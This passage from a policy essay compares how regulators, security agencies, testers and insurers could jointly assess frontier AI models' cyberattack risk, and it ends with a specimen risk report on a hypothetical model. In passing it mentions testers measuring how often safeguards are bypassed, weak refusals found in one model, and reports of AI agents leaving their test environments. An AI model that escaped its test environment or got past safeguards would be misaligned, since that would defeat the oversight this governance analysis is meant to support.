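| EU AI Office | Supervises developers under the AI Act | Developers' risk assessments and reports of serious incidents |
| Private testers, such as SecureBio and Irregular | Test models before or after release | How often attempts to get past safeguards succeed |
| Cyber and intelligence agencies, such as the NCSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Track attackers and warn potential victims | Threat intelligence and incident reports |
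| Insurers | Set the price of cover against cyberattacks | Claims, which record what attacks cost |

AISI and the AI Office have very different powers. AISI can test a model and publish a warning, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can evaluate a model itself under the AI Act and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission could therefore test, assess and decide, much as the EPA does with pesticides.

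The United States has split the work between a civilian centre and the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any agency to require a licence.

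Under this order, the NSA assesses a model's hazard but does not have to estimate how many attackers will use it. The developer still decides whether to release the model. The framework for voluntary access was ready in August, but the White House had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. They would be less independent of the government, which funds them, and many have long worked for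 the agencies whose judgements they would check.

The federation also points out that nobody has published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. This raises a question of fairness, and it also leaves a gap in the evidence on exposure, because outsiders who do not know who qualifies cannot judge how likely a dangerous model is to reach the wrong people.

The civilian centre, CAISI, has become less visible. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, it had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials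 could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

The White House has asked companies to police themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies keep their promises. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such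 a body could have excellent access to companies' data, but its independence would depend on who paid for it and who could dismiss its leaders.

### Scattered evidence about exposure

No developer, security agency or insurer can estimate exposure well by itself. A developer's logs show suspicious requests to its own models, but not what the same people do with a rival's model or a downloaded one. Security agencies investigate attacks but often cannot tell which model the attackers used. Insurers know what attacks cost, but only for the customers they cover.

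Suppose a developer closes 500 suspicious accounts in a year, a security agency investigates 40 attacks in which criminals used AI, and insurers pay $80 million for attacks of the same kind. Someone would need to match the accounts, attacks and claims to connect these figures. Dividing 40 by 500 gives 8%, but that may not be the share of these users who carried out an attack, because some attackers may have used other models and some account holders may have been students or security professionals. Similarly, $80 million divided by 40 may not be the average payout per attack, since the insurers may have paid for attacks the agency never heard about.

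No body in the table seems to have a clear duty to do this. The executive order creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities and repairing them. It could help defenders a great deal, but its job does not include counting attempted attacks or estimating losses. Companies that sign the EU's code have to estimate risk, but they cannot demand a rival's logs or a government's intelligence. The AI Office can compare companies' estimates, but they may all rest on the same guess about attackers.

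Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 workshop report lists usage logs, threat intelligence and incident databases among the evidence that could keep risk models up to date. It leaves open who should have access to each source, and who has the mandate and resources to act on it. Participants generally thought that new evidence, such as a novel kind of attack or a much more capable model, should prompt an update, so that assessors need not rely on a fixed schedule. That would work only if the people who maintain the risk model hear about the new evidence.

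### What the workshop proposed

Some of the workshop's participants argued that developers should build at least the baseline risk models, which outside evaluators would then check, challenge or extend with independent information. This makes sense because a developer knows its model and customers best, and because it puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. But the developer's first draft could limit which risks everyone else considers. If a company leaves out a kind of attack, outsiders who only check its numbers may never notice, so outside evaluators also need the time and authority to add their own scenarios.

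Participants also thought that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. In practice, it can be hard to separate auditing from providing services. SecureBio told OpenAI about the weak refusals it had found in GPT-6.2 Astra, and then tested OpenAI's repair. Reporting a fault is an ordinary part of testing, but if SecureBio had designed the repair, it would have been testing its own work.

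An auditor may also go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again. Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning evaluators at random, which would weaken that incentive because the developer could not choose a lenient evaluator.

Participants favoured tiered disclosure to protect secrets. The public would see a risk model's general findings, while trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and numbers. For example, a public report could explain that an attack depends mainly on stolen passwords, and a restricted version could name the systems where stolen passwords work best. Participants noted that a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere.

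They also wanted legal protection for anyone who reports a danger in good faith before a fix exists. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to keep quiet.

One institution suggested as a template for AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draws on many independently developed climate models and summarises the results for governments. An AI equivalent could compare the risk models of several companies and institutes, and tell governments where the models agree. But the IPCC works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. Jackson and colleagues write that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change, compared with the upper range of projections. They expect similar pressure on an AI panel, because developers and their governments have strong reasons to play down the risks.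 Speed would be another problem, since the IPCC's main reports take years.

The other example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. According to Jackson and colleagues, it began because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators. Participants wanted a similar trusted third party for AI that belonged to neither government nor industry. NASA is itself a government agency, so the system's success suggests that the most important condition is that the body receiving reports cannot punish the people who send them.

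Jackson and colleagues mention no flaws in the aviation system, but voluntary reporting cannot show how often something happens, which is an important limitation for risk assessment. If reports of AI agents leaving their test environments rose from 50 to 100 a year, such incidents might have doubled, or staff might have become twice as willing to report them. The reports would still help assessors find new kinds of failure. To estimate a rate, assessors would also need to know how many tests the companies ran and what share of incidents went unreported.

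### Three possible designs

A government could have one body test capability, estimate exposure and make the decision. It could also divide these tasks among separate bodies, which could either publish whenever each is ready or publish together.

| Design | Independence | Access to secrets | Speed | Public clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body for everything | Weakest | Best | Fastest | Good only if it explains the assessment and the decision separately |
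| Separate bodies, separate publication | Strongest | Weakest | Quick first verdict, slow full picture | Poor |
| Separate bodies, joint publication | Strong if each signs its own findings | Good if staff have security clearance | Slow unless the exposure work comes first | Best |

A single body can combine test results with classified intelligence and act the same day. This would be the best design for an emergency, such as a model that is already helping criminals attack hospitals. But the people who approved a model would also judge whether new tests prove them wrong. Developers are in this position now, and sales give them another reason to approve their own models. The Red Book's written assessments and outside reviewers would reduce this problem but not remove it.

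Separate publication makes it hardest for one institution to influence another. But with glyphosate, it also left the public with verdicts that were published months or years apart and were hard to compare. This problem could be worse for AI models. If a testing institute published its result in March and a security agency published its estimate of attacks in October, the developer might already have withdrawn the model.

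Joint publication worked reasonably well for aspartame. The main danger of publishing jointly is that each body softens its findings to avoid an embarrassing disagreement, as can happen in the IPCC. IARC and JECFA avoided this by publishing different conclusions about the hazard. Joint publications on AI should likewise let each body sign its own findings and state openly where it disagrees.

The strongest objection to the joint design is delay, but much of the exposure work does not depend on the new model. A security agency can estimate in advance how many criminal groups there are, whom they target and what their attacks cost. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days. Suppose testing takes that long, an exposure estimate takes 60 days, and combining them takes a week. The report would take 85 days if the agency started its estimate after the tests ended, but only 25 if the estimate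 was ready before the model arrived, which is within the 30 days that the American order allows for access.

The joint design therefore seems best for most frontier models, provided it has a firm deadline and someone may act first in an emergency. It would not guarantee independence, because CAISI and the NSA both belong to the executive branch, and a White House that could delay one body's findings could probably delay a joint report too. A law requiring publication by a fixed date, with only specified secrets removed, would protect the report better than more committees would.

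### A specimen report

The following report on a hypothetical model shows how the joint design might work. It covers only ransomware attacks on medium-sized companies in one country.

| Statement | Signed by | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What was tested | Testing institute | With its safeguards off, the model took over a simulated company network in 12 of 20 attempts (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%). The network had automated protection but no security team. The institute did not test whether the model attacks systems unprompted. |
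| What exposure is assumed | Security agency, with data from developers and insurers | Criminals make 2,000 serious attempts a year (1,000 to 4,000). Each success costs $2 million ($1 million to $4 million). If only verified businesses get access, criminals will use the model in 10% of attempts (5% to 20%). |
| The resulting risk | Institute and agency together | Experts who took security teams into account think the model would raise the success rate of an attempt from 5% to 10% (6% to 20%). It would therefore add about 10 successful attacks and $20 million of losses a year ($0.5 million to $480 million). |
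| Who decided what | Regulator and developer, each for its own decision | The regulator set a limit of $100 million a year in added losses. The developer chose to offer the model to verified businesses for three months. The regulator allowed this, although the highest estimate exceeds the limit, because defenders need the model and the developer can withdraw it. |

The central estimate comes from multiplying 2,000 attempts by the 10% that involve the model, by the five-point rise in the success rate and by $2 million. The ends of the range assume that every input is at its lowest or highest plausible value at once, which is unlikely. The range still reflects how little anyone knows, and it shows that the regulator made a judgement it could not have derived from the numbers alone.

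Keeping the statements separate would also help a journalist who wanted to report the 60% figure. It is the model's success rate on a network where nobody was responding to the attack, whereas the experts expect a 10% success rate in real attacks. The named source for each figure could answer the journalist's questions. The security agency could put the evidence for its estimate of attempted attacks, such as the names of criminal groups, in a classified annex for the regulator and a few cleared reviewers.

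If the developer later wanted to publish the model's weights, the institute would need to check what attackers could do after retraining the model. Even if the 60% did not change, the agency might estimate that criminals would use the model in 60% of attempts instead of 10%. The added losses would then rise to $120 million a year (2,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 × $2 million), which is above the limit. The developer also could no longer withdraw the model, so the regulator would need to reconsider both of its reasons for allowing the first release.
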